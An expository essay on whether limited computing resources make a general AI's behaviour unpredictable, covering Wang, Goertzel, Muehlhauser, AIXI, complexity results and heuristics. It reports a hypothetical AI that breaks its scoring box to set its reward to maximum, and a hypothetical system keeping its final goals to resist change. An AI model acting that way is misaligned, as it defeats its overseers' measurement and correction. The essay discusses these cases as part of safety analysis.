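# Limited computation and predictable behaviour in general intelligence: the argument from resource constraints

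## The argument and what "predictable" means in it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is machine intelligence that can handle almost any kind of task, including kinds its builders did not foresee. The argument from resource constraints is that, because every computer has limited speed and memory, nobody can fully predict or guarantee how such a machine will behave. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, and Ben Goertzel, who has run the annual AGI research conference since 2006, have both defended versions of this argument. Both concluded that the machine would need a good upbringing, because nobody could prove in advance that it would behave well.

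The reasoning has four steps:

1. Any general intelligence that people can build has a limited computation budget, meaning the time, memory and hardware operations it may use, for one decision or over its whole run.
2. Its tasks demand more than that budget.
3. It must therefore take shortcuts and adapt to its experience.
4. Nobody can predict or guarantee the behaviour of a system that works in this way.

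Hardly anyone disputes that computing resources are limited. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), a paper on machines that improve themselves, starts from the fact that all physical systems have finite computing power, memory and time, and concludes that they should not be expected to behave optimally. This conclusion is modest, because suboptimal behaviour can still be predictable. An eight-digit pocket calculator, for example, gets one third slightly wrong, but it makes the same error every time.

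A limited budget can still be large enough for the work at hand, so the claim that tasks exceed it needs separate support. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) supplies that support by defining intelligence as the capacity to adapt while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system is finite, with roughly constant speed and memory. It works in real time, so new tasks may arrive at any moment and a late answer loses value. It is also open, meaning that nobody restricts the content of its tasks, some of which will contradict its beliefs or exceed its skills. Wang contrasts this with the "bounded rationality" of the economist Herbert Simon. A merely bounded system can stay within its limits by accepting only tasks it can finish, which an open system cannot do. Most software does restrict its tasks in this way. Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*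 gives the example of an algorithm that needs three seconds, so that a user who waits two seconds gets nothing and one who waits seven gets nothing extra.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter rejected resource limits as part of any definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn as well as a person, they wrote, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. Their own theoretical standard, an ideal agent called AIXI, has unlimited computation. Wang replied in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that limited and unlimited systems differ in their basic properties, and that a limited system need not come to resemble an unlimited one as its resources grow. The argument from resource constraints depends on whether the machines people build will take on open-ended work, whatever their abilities are called, so it does not require settling this dispute.

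Such work calls for heuristics, which are rules that give a usable answer with little computation but don't guarantee the best one. A courier with twenty parcels, for example, can make the stops in about 2.4 quintillion orders, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need 77 years. The rule "drive to the nearest stop not yet visited" takes only 210 comparisons of distance. On most maps it gives a reasonably short route, but on some it leaves a remote stop until last, and the courier drives much further than necessary. Computer scientists call the most unfavourable input of a given size the worst case, and distinguish it from the typical case, the kind of input that comes up in practice. Many proofs that a problem is intractable concern only the worst case, so a system with limited computation may still do well in practice.

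Wang (2009), in *Case-by-Case Problem Solving*, built on a similar distinction. People usually need to sort a particular list and seldom need a method for sorting every possible list. He therefore proposed that a machine without a general method it has the resources to run should treat each problem as it comes, using whatever knowledge and time it has at that moment. He acknowledged that this makes the machine more flexible "at the cost of predictability".

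The courier's rule is a shortcut that uses some extra petrol, but it doesn't make the route less predictable, since anyone who has the map and the rule can work out the route in advance. Adaptation is a greater threat to predictability, because a courier who revises the rule after each day's traffic will soon drive routes that nobody predicted. How much that matters depends on what the forecaster wanted to know.

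### Five senses of "predictable"

Output prediction means saying in advance exactly what a system will do or write. A music box is predictable in this sense because the pins on its cylinder fix every note. Outcome prediction means saying what result a system will bring about without knowing its steps. A taxi passenger can usually make only this second kind of prediction, expecting to reach the station without knowing which streets the driver will take.

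A property guarantee is a proof or firm bound showing that behaviour will always satisfy a stated condition. For example, a bicycle lock with three dials has 1,000 codes, so a person who tries each code once, in any order, opens it within 1,000 attempts.

Statistical prediction means forecasting how often something will happen over many cases. In *Explaining the Unpredictable*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes described a spoon balanced on a knife edge. Nobody can tell which way a passing truck will tip it, but a hundred falls look much like a hundred tosses of a fair coin.

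A system is stable if small changes in its input or circumstances cause only small changes in its behaviour. A shower tap is unstable, for example, if a slight turn takes the water from cold to scalding.

A system can be predictable in one of these senses and not in another. A password check is perfectly predictable but quite unstable, since one wrong letter turns acceptance into refusal. For the courier who learns from traffic, the argument succeeds against output prediction, because nobody can write down Thursday's route on Monday. It may fail against outcome prediction, because the dispatcher can still be confident that the parcels will arrive by six. The firm can also use its records to make a statistical forecast of late days per month. A limit on computation can even create a property guarantee. A program always stops if a timer cuts it off after a million steps, even though no general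 method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop.

### The dialogues of 2012

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser was the executive director of the Singularity Institute, an AGI safety research institute that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wanted safety research to move faster than capabilities research, and he published written debates with several AGI researchers.

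In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*, Muehlhauser and Wang (2012) disagreed about whether designers could make a machine safe by choosing its goals. Wang thought they could not, because an adaptive system uses its beliefs to derive new goals from old ones, and the new goals need not follow logically from the originals. To control them, a designer would have to control everything the system experiences, which is practically impossible. He added that people disagree about which goals to install, and that even a machine with agreed, enforced goals could do damage through ignorance in a novel situation. He concluded that safety cannot be guaranteed, but that people should still make such systems as safe as they can.

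Only part of this argument rests on limited computation. People would disagree about goals however fast a machine was, and a machine of unlimited speed would still be ignorant of things it had never observed. Wang denied that a machine's properties could be guaranteed, but he allowed that claims about its safety could have strong evidence behind them, so his position does not rule out statistical prediction.

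Two days later he put the point as a dilemma. If designers fixed the system's goals, knowledge and resources, they might guarantee its safety, but it would then be an ordinary computer and no longer intelligent. This is close to true by definition for Wang, who treats "having a constant and invariant ability" as the opposite of intelligence. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a peer-reviewed reply to him, proposes giving more weight to success at tasks. By that measure, a language model whose parameters stay fixed after training can still rank high, because it handles a very wide range of work.

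The dilemma also leaves out systems that are only partly fixed. The definition of an adaptive system in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) requires one kind of constancy, since adapting to one task must not destroy competence on earlier ones. Wang's own reasoning system, NARS, is also partly fixed. As Wang describes it, the inference rules, control routines and list of executable operations are mostly built in, while beliefs, goals and skills change with experience. A guarantee could cover the built-in part. If the list contains no operation for sending money, the system can't learn to send any itself, though it might still persuade a person to do so.

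In his answer of 19 April, Muehlhauser agreed that nobody can predict a system's outputs exactly, even if its final goals are fixed, because its behaviour also depends on its knowledge and resources. But he argued that outcomes can be predicted. An observer who knows a capable system's final goals can expect its actions to serve them, and can expect success more confidently the more knowledge and resources it has. His example was a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to finish the video game *Super Mario Bros.* in half an hour. Nobody could list its button presses beforehand, but it would very probably finish in time. He added, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that an advanced system has a reason to keep its final goals, since it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later.

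This reply holds only if the machine has ample resources and people know its final goals. Wang's definition excludes ample resources, but what counts as ample depends on the task. A machine too slow to plan a national economy may have far more resources than it needs to play a video game. Muehlhauser conceded more on the second condition, admitting that nobody knew how to tell a superintelligent machine to do what people want. He therefore took no comfort in predictability, since he expected a machine to pursue a badly specified goal all too reliably. The two men ended the exchange the next day without agreement.

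Goertzel's argument relied more directly on the limits of computing power. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Muehlhauser treated probability theory as the ideal for any reasoner. Goertzel replied that the rules of probability follow from Cox's axioms, one of which requires different paths to the same conclusion to yield the same estimate. He argued that only a mind with arbitrarily much computing power could ensure this. A limited reasoner may give two answers to one question, depending on how it reached them. Muehlhauser responded that finite beings can approximate the ideal. Goertzel answered that no theorem identifies the best way to reason when computation is very scarce, so nobody had shown that approximating probability theory is the right policy.

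They then discussed a machine whose only goal is to reshape every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser thought it unlikely that the machine would change that goal. Goertzel doubted that such a machine could exist. He argued that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation compared with many other intelligent processes, so a real system would run partly on implicit processes that interact with its surroundings, and it might drift from some goals toward others. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, and said that Muehlhauser had none for the opposite view. Limits on computation matter to his position. When asked how he would ideally build an AI, he named GOLEM, his design for the case where computation is no issue, and said it might plausibly keep its initial goals through repeated self-modification. He was unsure whether anyone could ever build it.

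Even if constantly checking its conduct against its goals takes a machine too much computation, it doesn't follow that the machine will drift from those goals. It could run on processes that need little computation most of the time and check at intervals, much as a household can go through its accounts once a month without thinking about money every hour. Whether that would be enough depends on how far the machine can stray between checks, and the dialogue contains no estimate of this.

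Three years later, Goertzel (2015) discussed his own OpenCog project in *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's book of that name. He and his colleagues had designed OpenCog around formally stated goals, but he wrote that in a complex environment those goals would guide the system without rigorously driving it, and its other dynamics could help to redefine them. He compared this to a child, who gets better at existing pursuits but also comes to care about different things. He called such development "necessarily unpredictable", both for the system that undergoes it and for simpler systems around it. A machine that kept maximising its original goals would not develop. The conclusion resembles Wang's dilemma, but scarce computation plays almost no part in the reasoning, which relies instead on growth and contact with the world, neither of which faster hardware would remove.

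Goertzel's later writing is less pessimistic about what designers can achieve. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he looked for higher-order goals that would let a machine rewrite itself while preserving certain critical invariants. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (October 2025), he repeated that nothing can guarantee good outcomes, but argued that the right architecture, ownership and early uses would make them more likely. This is a rough statistical forecast.

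### Why a deterministic system can be unpredictable

A system is deterministic if its present state and its inputs fix what it does next. Most programs are deterministic unless someone adds randomness, but they are not necessarily predictable, because real forecasters have incomplete data and limited computation. Runestone Academy's *Determinism*, a textbook chapter, quotes the classic picture that links determinism to predictability, known as Laplace's demon. The demon is an intellect with complete data about the universe and the capacity to analyse it, and nothing would be uncertain to it.

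Incomplete data ruins a forecast when small differences grow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a cone that tips over from an unstable position, where starting points that lie close together lead to paths that quickly separate. The rate of growth matters. Suppose a measurement is off by one billionth. If the error grows by another billionth at each step, it is still negligible after thirty steps, but if it doubles at each step, it has passed one unit by then. Measuring ten times more precisely at the start would delay that by only three or four steps.

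Complete data may not be enough to predict what a program will do if the prediction takes too much computation. For some processes, the only known way to find the result is to carry out the same steps, which takes about as much computation as the process itself. Wang described NARS in these terms. Each step follows an ordinary algorithm, but the sequence of steps forms while the system runs and depends on what is in its memory, which changes with every problem it works on. NARS can therefore treat the same question differently the second time it is asked. (It also makes weighted random choices, but the changing memory would have this effect without them.) An engineer can record the steps and explain the answer afterwards, but the record is of little use for predicting later answers because the same circumstances may never recur.

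Wang made an exception for an observer who knows everything the system has experienced and will shortly experience, and who can simulate it in full detail. This exception is large for software, because engineers can copy a program's memory, log its inputs and run it again, which nobody can do with a person. The output of a system in use remains unpredictable, because the system is receiving inputs that nobody has logged yet.

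### Bias and variance

A tester who cannot predict a system's individual answers can still measure what kind of errors it makes. Bias is the part of the error that repeats from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. Suppose a jar holds 100 beads and three systems each estimate the number ten times. Each system's average squared error equals its squared bias (the square of the gap between its average answer and the true number) plus its variance (the average squared distance of its answers from their own average).

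| System | Ten answers | Average | Squared bias | Variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 every time | 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 90 five times, 110 five times | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| C | 98 five times, 114 five times | 106 | 36 | 64 | 100 |

By this measure all three are equally inaccurate. They differ in error-incoherence, the share of the total error that comes from variance, which is zero for A, 100 per cent for B and 64 per cent for C. System A is wrong in the same way every time, so anyone who has noticed the pattern can predict its next answer and correct it by subtracting ten. System B is right on average, so averaging many runs removes the error, but nobody can predict whether a single answer will be too high or too low. On multiple-choice questions, where answers can't be averaged, a tester can compare the most frequent answer with the correct one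 to find the bias, and count departures from the most frequent answer to find the variance.

The courier's shortcut can produce either bias or variance. The nearest-stop rule gives the same route every time it is run on the same map, so it always wastes the same number of miles, and all of its error is bias. A program that tries a thousand random routes and keeps the shortest is also limited by time, but the number of miles it wastes changes from run to run, so some of its error is variance.

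## Ideal agents and the cost of making them computable

The argument from resource constraints assumes that limited computation forces a machine to take shortcuts. One way to test this is to take an agent that uses no shortcuts and work out how much computation it would need. The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, which *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) presents as a way of acting well in any unknown world, given unlimited computation.

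### How AIXI chooses an action

In each cycle, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime. It starts without knowing what kind of world it is in, so it considers every world that a computer program could generate. Each world has a starting weight that roughly halves with every extra bit in the length of its program. As percepts arrive, worlds whose programs predicted them badly lose weight, and AIXI uses the updated mixture of worlds to forecast the results of every possible plan.

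Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, write this mixture as ξ (the Greek letter xi):

ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ w(ν) × ν(percepts | actions)

The sum runs over all the worlds ν. The starting weight of a world is w(ν), and ν(percepts | actions) is the probability of those percepts in that world if the agent takes those actions. If the agent's life ends after cycle m, its choice in cycle t is the action aₜ that gives the highest value to

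Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] × ξ(eₜ … eₘ | past, aₜ … aₘ)

Here Σ(e) adds up the results for all possible next percepts, max(a) picks the best reply to each, and the r's are rewards. AIXI thus follows every possible future to the end of its life, as a perfect chess player would follow every line of play to the end of the game.

Suppose only two worlds still fit the agent's experience, one with a 10-bit program and one with a 12-bit program. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the probabilities are 80 and 20 per cent. One cycle remains. The left lever gives a reward of 1 in the first world and 0 in the second, and the right lever gives 0 in the first and 3 in the second. The expected reward is 0.8 for the left lever and 0.6 for the right, so AIXI pulls the left. If the right lever gave 5 instead of 3, its expected reward would be 1.0, and AIXI would pull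 that one.

Apart from ties, the formula determines every action, so an observer with unlimited computation who knew the weights and the history could predict what the agent would do. But no computer can evaluate the formula, because the mixture covers infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without producing another percept, and no general method can identify these.

For some incomputable quantities, a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, although nobody can tell when it has settled. Leike and Hutter proved that no program can do even this for AIXI. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly equal value. Either will do, but confirming that they are equal may take infinitely precise estimates, and a program that keeps refining its estimates could switch between them forever. Leike and Hutter avoided the problem by accepting any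 action within a small margin of the best and by defining future value slightly differently. With these changes, a program's guesses about what the agent will do eventually settle.

AIXI may not behave well even with unlimited computation. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reviews results showing that badly chosen starting weights can keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally. This problem doesn't come from limited speed or memory, and extra exploration can fix it.

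### AIXItl and its price

Hutter designed AIXItl so that a computer could run it. It considers only programs that are at most l bits long and use at most t steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and a claim about how much reward will follow.

Before its first action, AIXItl searches every string up to a chosen length for proofs that a program never overestimates the expected reward of its actions under ξ. It keeps the programs of at most l bits that have such a proof. In every cycle, it runs them all, stops any that exceed t steps, and takes the action with the highest estimated reward. Hutter proved that, measured by reward estimates proven not to be too high, AIXItl does at least as well as any program that meets the same limits and has a short enough proof.

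The price is a running time per cycle that grows as t × 2^l. If t is 1,000 steps and the computer performs a billion steps per second, the costs are roughly these:

| Program length l | Steps per action | Time per action |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 billion | 1 second |
| 40 bits | 1.1 million billion | 13 days |
| 60 bits | 1.2 thousand billion billion | 36,500 years |

Sixty bits holds seven and a half characters of ordinary text. A computer a thousand times faster could handle programs only about ten bits longer. The initial search for proofs happens only once, but Hutter expected it to take much longer still, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. In an earlier paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, he wrote that the best imaginable result would be an agent that matches every t-step program while using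 only t steps itself, but he could realistically hope only for a slowdown by a factor of 2^l.

Hutter's practical conclusion supports the argument from resource constraints. He thought a few formulas capture intelligence in theory, but agreed that a real system needs special-purpose methods from the beginning to reduce computation. He also noted that AIXItl may reject a good program if justifying its actions takes too long, or if there is no short proof that it never overstates its expected reward.

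### Hard problems and rough answers

AIXItl is slow because it searches exhaustively, which a cleverer method might not need to do. Showing that shortcuts are unavoidable requires showing that every method is slow. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, comes close to showing this. In this theory, a method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would give an efficient method for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, which is the conjecture that P is not equal to NP.

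Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact Bayesian inference in belief networks is NP-hard. A belief network is a diagram in which each variable has a small table of probabilities that depend on a few other variables. Doctors can use one to infer diseases from symptoms. Cooper's proof turns logical formulas into networks. Each letter in a formula becomes a fair coin, and further variables work out whether the formula is true. The final variable's probability of being true is above zero exactly when some combination of true and false letters satisfies the formula. Anyone who could always compute that probability efficiently could therefore tell whether any formula can be satisfied, and so could efficiently solve every problem in NP.

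In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximate answers can be just as hard to get. Suppose a method always estimates a conditional probability with an error below one half, which is barely better than no answer. It can then estimate the probability that the first letter is true, given that the formula is true. If the estimate is at least one half, the real probability is above zero, so some solution has that letter true. If the estimate is lower, some solution has it false. Fixing the letter at that value and repeating the process for each remaining letter gives a complete solution, if one exists. Even this rough method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem.

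Choosing a good action doesn't require knowing every probability, but Liu (2026) showed in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* that it can still be computationally hard. In Liu's model, a decision maker has a fixed list of actions and pay-offs, sees a signal, and has a full description of the process that generated it. Suppose taking an umbrella is worth 10 if it rains and 6 if it doesn't, while leaving it at home is worth 2 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. Someone who always takes the umbrella gets at least 60 per cent of the best possible pay-off without looking at the signal. Liu's theorem implies that, unless P equals NP, no efficient deterministic method can guarantee more than 60 per cent after every signal from every possible process, even if there are only two possible signals.

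In this case the efficient policy is to carry an umbrella every day, which makes the person's behaviour completely predictable. So limited computation can make behaviour rigid as well as erratic.

Liu also found a method that works in some cases. If the guarantee only has to hold on average over the signals, and the number of possible signals is not too large, the decision maker can simulate the process many times and choose whatever worked best in the simulations. This comes close to the best pay-off with high probability but never with certainty, because a sample can always be unrepresentative.

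### The Unique Games result

In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that one of its AI models had found. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the conjecture as the claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even when a poor approximation is enough.

A unique game is a colouring puzzle on a network. Each link has a rule that pairs the colours, so the colour at one end allows exactly one colour at the other. If a perfect colouring exists, you can find it easily by choosing a colour for one point, following the links, and starting again with another colour if a rule fails. This method doesn't work when even the best colouring breaks a few rules. According to the abstract in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the proof covers every fixed pair of small error margins. For example, with enough colours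 it is NP-hard to distinguish networks in which 99 per cent of the rules can hold from networks in which at most 1 per cent can.

The result has consequences beyond colouring puzzles. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, unless P equals NP, it rules out, for a range of optimisation problems, even slightly better approximations than those from a standard technique called semidefinite programming.

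A related problem shows what this means for a limited machine. A town wants to place as few cameras as possible at its junctions so that every street has a camera at one end or both. A simple rule is to pick any street with no camera at either end, put one at each end, and repeat until every street is covered. The picked streets share no junctions, so any solution needs a separate camera for each of them. The rule uses two cameras for each, so it never uses more than twice the minimum. The OpenAI collection includes a separate proof that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard.

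If P differs from NP, the town therefore can't have an efficient method that guarantees a result within 1.99 times the minimum on every map. But there is still a bound on how bad the simple rule's result can be. Even when a theorem shows that a machine must use a heuristic, that heuristic can have guaranteed properties, so concluding that nobody can guarantee the machine's behaviour requires a further argument.

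### How far the hardness results reach

These results are conditional, because P versus NP was still open in December 2026 and conjectures of this kind can fail. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which the time needed to solve a standard type of logical puzzle grows exponentially with the number of variables. It published the proof along with a version for the proof checker Lean. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, pointed out that refuting the hypothesis would not show that P equals NP. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input of that size, so the refutation would not change what real machines can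 compute.

The results also concern the worst case. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter and Legg, notes that approximate solutions often perform well in practice with far less computation than the worst-case bounds suggest. Liu likewise stresses that particular signal processes may have a structure that makes good choices easy. For example, a medical network based on real diseases need not resemble one built to encode a logical puzzle.

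The premise therefore holds in a limited form. If P differs from NP, no machine with a realistic budget can answer every question of these types correctly, and for some types it can't even guarantee a decent approximation. An open system in Wang's sense accepts whatever tasks arrive, so it could receive a question it can't answer correctly. The theorems don't establish how often this will happen, which is an empirical question.

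### Why general predictors are complex

Complexity theory measures running time, but a machine can also be hard to analyse because it is large. Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) examines whether a short program could be a very general predictor. Here, a predictor reads a sequence of zeros and ones and guesses the next digit, with unlimited time and data. It has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it.

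Every predictor gets every digit of some sequence wrong. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor to get its next guess, writing down the other digit, and repeating. The program is the predictor plus a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor able to learn every sequence up to complexity n must therefore have a complexity of about n or more. Legg concluded that no computable theory of prediction can be both elegant and highly general.

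Legg then proved that every consistent formal system has a complexity limit. For any complexity above this limit, nobody can prove within the system that a particular predictor learns all sequences up to that complexity. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one and print the predictor. The program would be a short description of a predictor that, by the previous theorem, has no short description. Legg estimated the limit at around 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, for reasonable choices of formal system. He argued that, past some point, work on very general predictors has to become mainly experimental.

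This matters for predictability because an experiment gives a statistical prediction, whereas a proof would have given a guarantee. But the theorem rules out only proofs of full generality, so narrower guarantees remain possible, such as a limit on a program's running time. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) uses a different argument to reach a comparable result, that no computable procedure can correctly decide for every system whether it counts as generally intelligent. This does not rule out a procedure that certifies some systems and gives no verdict on others.

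Another reason for caution, also from Legg's paper, is that the sequences that require a complex predictor are practically impossible to compute. If some program can produce each new digit in fewer than 2^n steps, where n is the digit's position, then one short, fixed predictor can learn the sequence. This predictor runs every program up to a certain length, much as AIXItl does, so it is very simple but too slow to be practical.

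A simple general method can therefore handle everything a real machine is likely to meet, provided there is no time limit. A machine that must answer quickly can't rely on such a method. It needs stored knowledge of which patterns are worth trying, and that knowledge takes up space. This conclusion is consistent with Hutter's remark about special-purpose methods, but it isn't a theorem.

It also fits a view that the economist Robin Hanson holds on different grounds. His *Irreducible Detail* lists fields that have good general theories but whose particulars are hard to predict, such as financial returns, ecosystems and code-breaking, which depends on knowing many specific things about codes and their weaknesses. Hanson also includes intelligence. He argues that human brains and ordinary software are capable mainly because they contain many powerful tools, none of them fully general, and that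 the architecture organising those tools usually matters less.

Hanson bases his view on a broad reading of several fields, and current AI supports only part of that view. The program that trains a large language model is short compared with the trained model, so engineers didn't have to write the model's detail by hand. But the model still contains that detail, in billions of learned numbers. An analyst can read the whole training program and still have little idea how the model will respond to an unusual request.

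A more detailed system is harder to analyse in advance because its parts can interact in more ways. A system with ten tools has 45 pairs that might interfere with each other, and a system with a thousand has 499,500. Testing each tool alone doesn't check any of these pairs. If the tools interact only through a few narrow channels, an analyst can rule out most of the pairs together, so the organisation of the tools may matter more for predictability than Hanson thinks it matters for ability.

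### The Ingenia proof

Today's engineers get large amounts of detail into a machine through learning. In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues argued in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that learning can't produce human-like intelligence with any realistic amount of computation.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagined an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can use any learning method and draw as many examples as she likes of how people behave in different situations. Her task is to find a program of limited size that behaves in a human-like way somewhat more often than chance. They showed that an efficient method for this task would also solve a problem that complexity theorists believe is intractable. They concluded that any AI systems built in the near future could at best be decoys of human cognition.

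Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. It requires the learning method to handle an essentially arbitrary distribution of situations and behaviour, but Dr Ingenia's examples come from people, whose behaviour has a particular structure. Guerzhoy saw two barriers to repairing the proof: it would need a precise definition of "human-like", and it would have to account for each learning method finding some patterns more easily than others.

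His objection is convincing. The proof uses no specific fact about human beings, so similar reasoning would seem to show that learning to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs is intractable, yet machines do this well. The proof establishes only that no efficient method can learn every kind of behaviour, which is another worst-case result. Even if the original conclusion were correct, it would limit how human-like a trained machine can be, and a machine very unlike a person can still be easy to predict.

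### Approximation or a difference in kind

If no real machine can be AIXI, it is unclear what AIXI can teach us about real machines. Muehlhauser answered Goertzel that finite reasoners can approximate the ideal. MIRI, the institute he had led, later defended the study of ideals more fully, arguing that someone who can't say how to solve a problem with a computer the size of Jupiter is probably missing a basic concept and isn't ready to write a practical program. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfect chess by searching every line of play. No machine could carry out this search. Deep Blue, the practical program that beat the world champion 46 years later, relied heavily on heuristics, but it also used concepts from Shannon's ideal, such as the tree of possible moves.

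MIRI also gave an example in which more computation makes things worse. Suppose a box scores a brute-force agent's answers. If the box is unbreakable, the agent will learn to answer well. If not, the highest-scoring plan is probably to open the box and set the score to the maximum. That outcome would be fairly predictable, as Muehlhauser feared, and nobody would want it. A weak agent might never find the plan to open the box.

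Wang and Legg and Hutter disagreed partly about what intelligence is. Wang held that limited and unlimited systems differ in kind. Legg and Hutter imagined that somebody discovers a vastly more powerful form of computing, and argued that it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent merely because their resources were no longer scarce. Wang replied in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that each assumption about knowledge and resources has its own model of rationality, which describes the right thing to do only where that assumption roughly holds.

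Hutter's discussion of secret codes shows how much AIXI can differ from a limited agent. Standard public-key codes are safe because finding the prime factors of a very large number takes too long. AIXI has unlimited computation, so it could easily learn the pattern in such a code and soon read the messages. A limited agent has to decide whether trying to break the code is worth the time. AIXI's formula doesn't help with that decision because, as *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out, the ideal policy ignores the agent's own computation. The alternative is to account for that computation from the start, as in bounded optimality, where the agent runs the program that does best among all those its machine can run.

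Wang is too general in denying that limited systems come to resemble the ideal as they grow. Hutter expected the behaviour of AIXItl to converge, in some sense, to that of AIXI as its limits on time and length increase. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model to predict internet text can count as a resource-bounded approximation of the universal predictor inside AIXI, and that this approximation improves with scale. They say that the arguments for taking this approach all the way to superintelligence are neither complete nor conclusive, and that today's models still have clear weaknesses in continual learning and robust planning.

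Convergence in the limit also isn't enough to predict an agent's individual actions. Two chess programs can be equally strong, and both closer to perfect play than any human, yet choose different moves in most positions. Someone who knows only that they approximate perfect play can expect both to beat an amateur, but can't predict either program's next move. Similarly, the closer an AIXI approximation's score came to the ideal, the more confidently an observer could expect it to collect reward, but its individual actions would still depend on the shortcuts its builders or training had given it.

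## Whether heuristics make behaviour erratic

The argument from resource constraints assumes that a machine that takes shortcuts will be hard to predict, but that depends on the shortcut. In the 1950s Herbert Simon described a shortcut he called satisficing. As Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) summarise it in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, a satisficer decides beforehand what would be good enough and stops searching at the first option that meets that standard.

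Suppose a tenant will take the first flat she views that costs under £900 a month and is within half an hour of her office. A friend who knows these limits and the order of her viewings can predict which flat she will rent. Even without knowing the order, the friend can be sure that any flat she rents will cost under £900 a month. If the tenant instead compared every flat in the city on twenty criteria, she might find a better home, but her choice would be much harder to predict.

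### Take-the-best

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues studied a heuristic called take-the-best, which chooses between two options by checking one clue at a time. It starts with the most reliable clue and stops at the first one that distinguishes between the options.

Suppose someone uses the rule and the clues in the table below to judge which of two cities has more people. For Marseille and Dijon, the first clue doesn't help, because neither is a national capital. Only Marseille has a metro, so the rule correctly picks Marseille after looking up four facts. For Canberra and Sydney, the rule stops at the first clue and picks Canberra, although Sydney has over ten times as many people.

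| Clue, most reliable first | Canberra | Sydney | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | yes | no | 1 |
| Metro line | no | yes | 0.5 |
| Seaport | no | yes | 0.25 |
| Summer Olympics host | no | yes | 0.125 |

The weights come from *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025), which uses the rule as a model of human choice. The last three weights add to 0.875, so together they can't outweigh the first. A rule that counted all the clues equally would pick Sydney by three to one.

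Take-the-best gets Canberra wrong every time, and all of its error is bias, as with the courier's nearest-stop rule. Anyone who has the list of clues can predict this mistake, as well as the ones it will make for Ottawa and Toronto and for Bern and Zurich. An observer without the list could work out the order of the four clues by asking at most six well-chosen questions, each setting one clue against another.

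### Why ignoring information can help

Gigerenzer and his colleagues also found that simple rules sometimes predict new cases better than methods that use all the available information. Psychologists call this a less-is-more effect. Bias and variance explain it, where variance now means how much a method's answer changes from one sample of data to another.

Suppose a baker opens six days a week. Average demand is 104 loaves on three of those days and 96 on the other three, with random variation of about ten loaves either way. To estimate the average demand for each day, she can keep a separate average for each day or use one average for all six. The table shows the expected squared error of each method, rounded to whole numbers.

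| Records kept | Method | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | One average | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 2 weeks | Six averages | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 weeks | One average | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| 10 weeks | Six averages | 0 | 10 | 10 |

With two weeks of records, her estimate is more accurate and more predictable if she ignores the day of the week and uses a single average. If she had kept records in a different fortnight, that average would typically have changed by about four loaves, while a separate average for each day would have changed by about ten. With ten weeks of records, the separate averages are more accurate.

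Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) found a similar reversal in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. Researchers' theories usually predicted people's choices better than machine learning did when there was only as much data as earlier experiments had collected, but machine learning predicted them better when there was much more.

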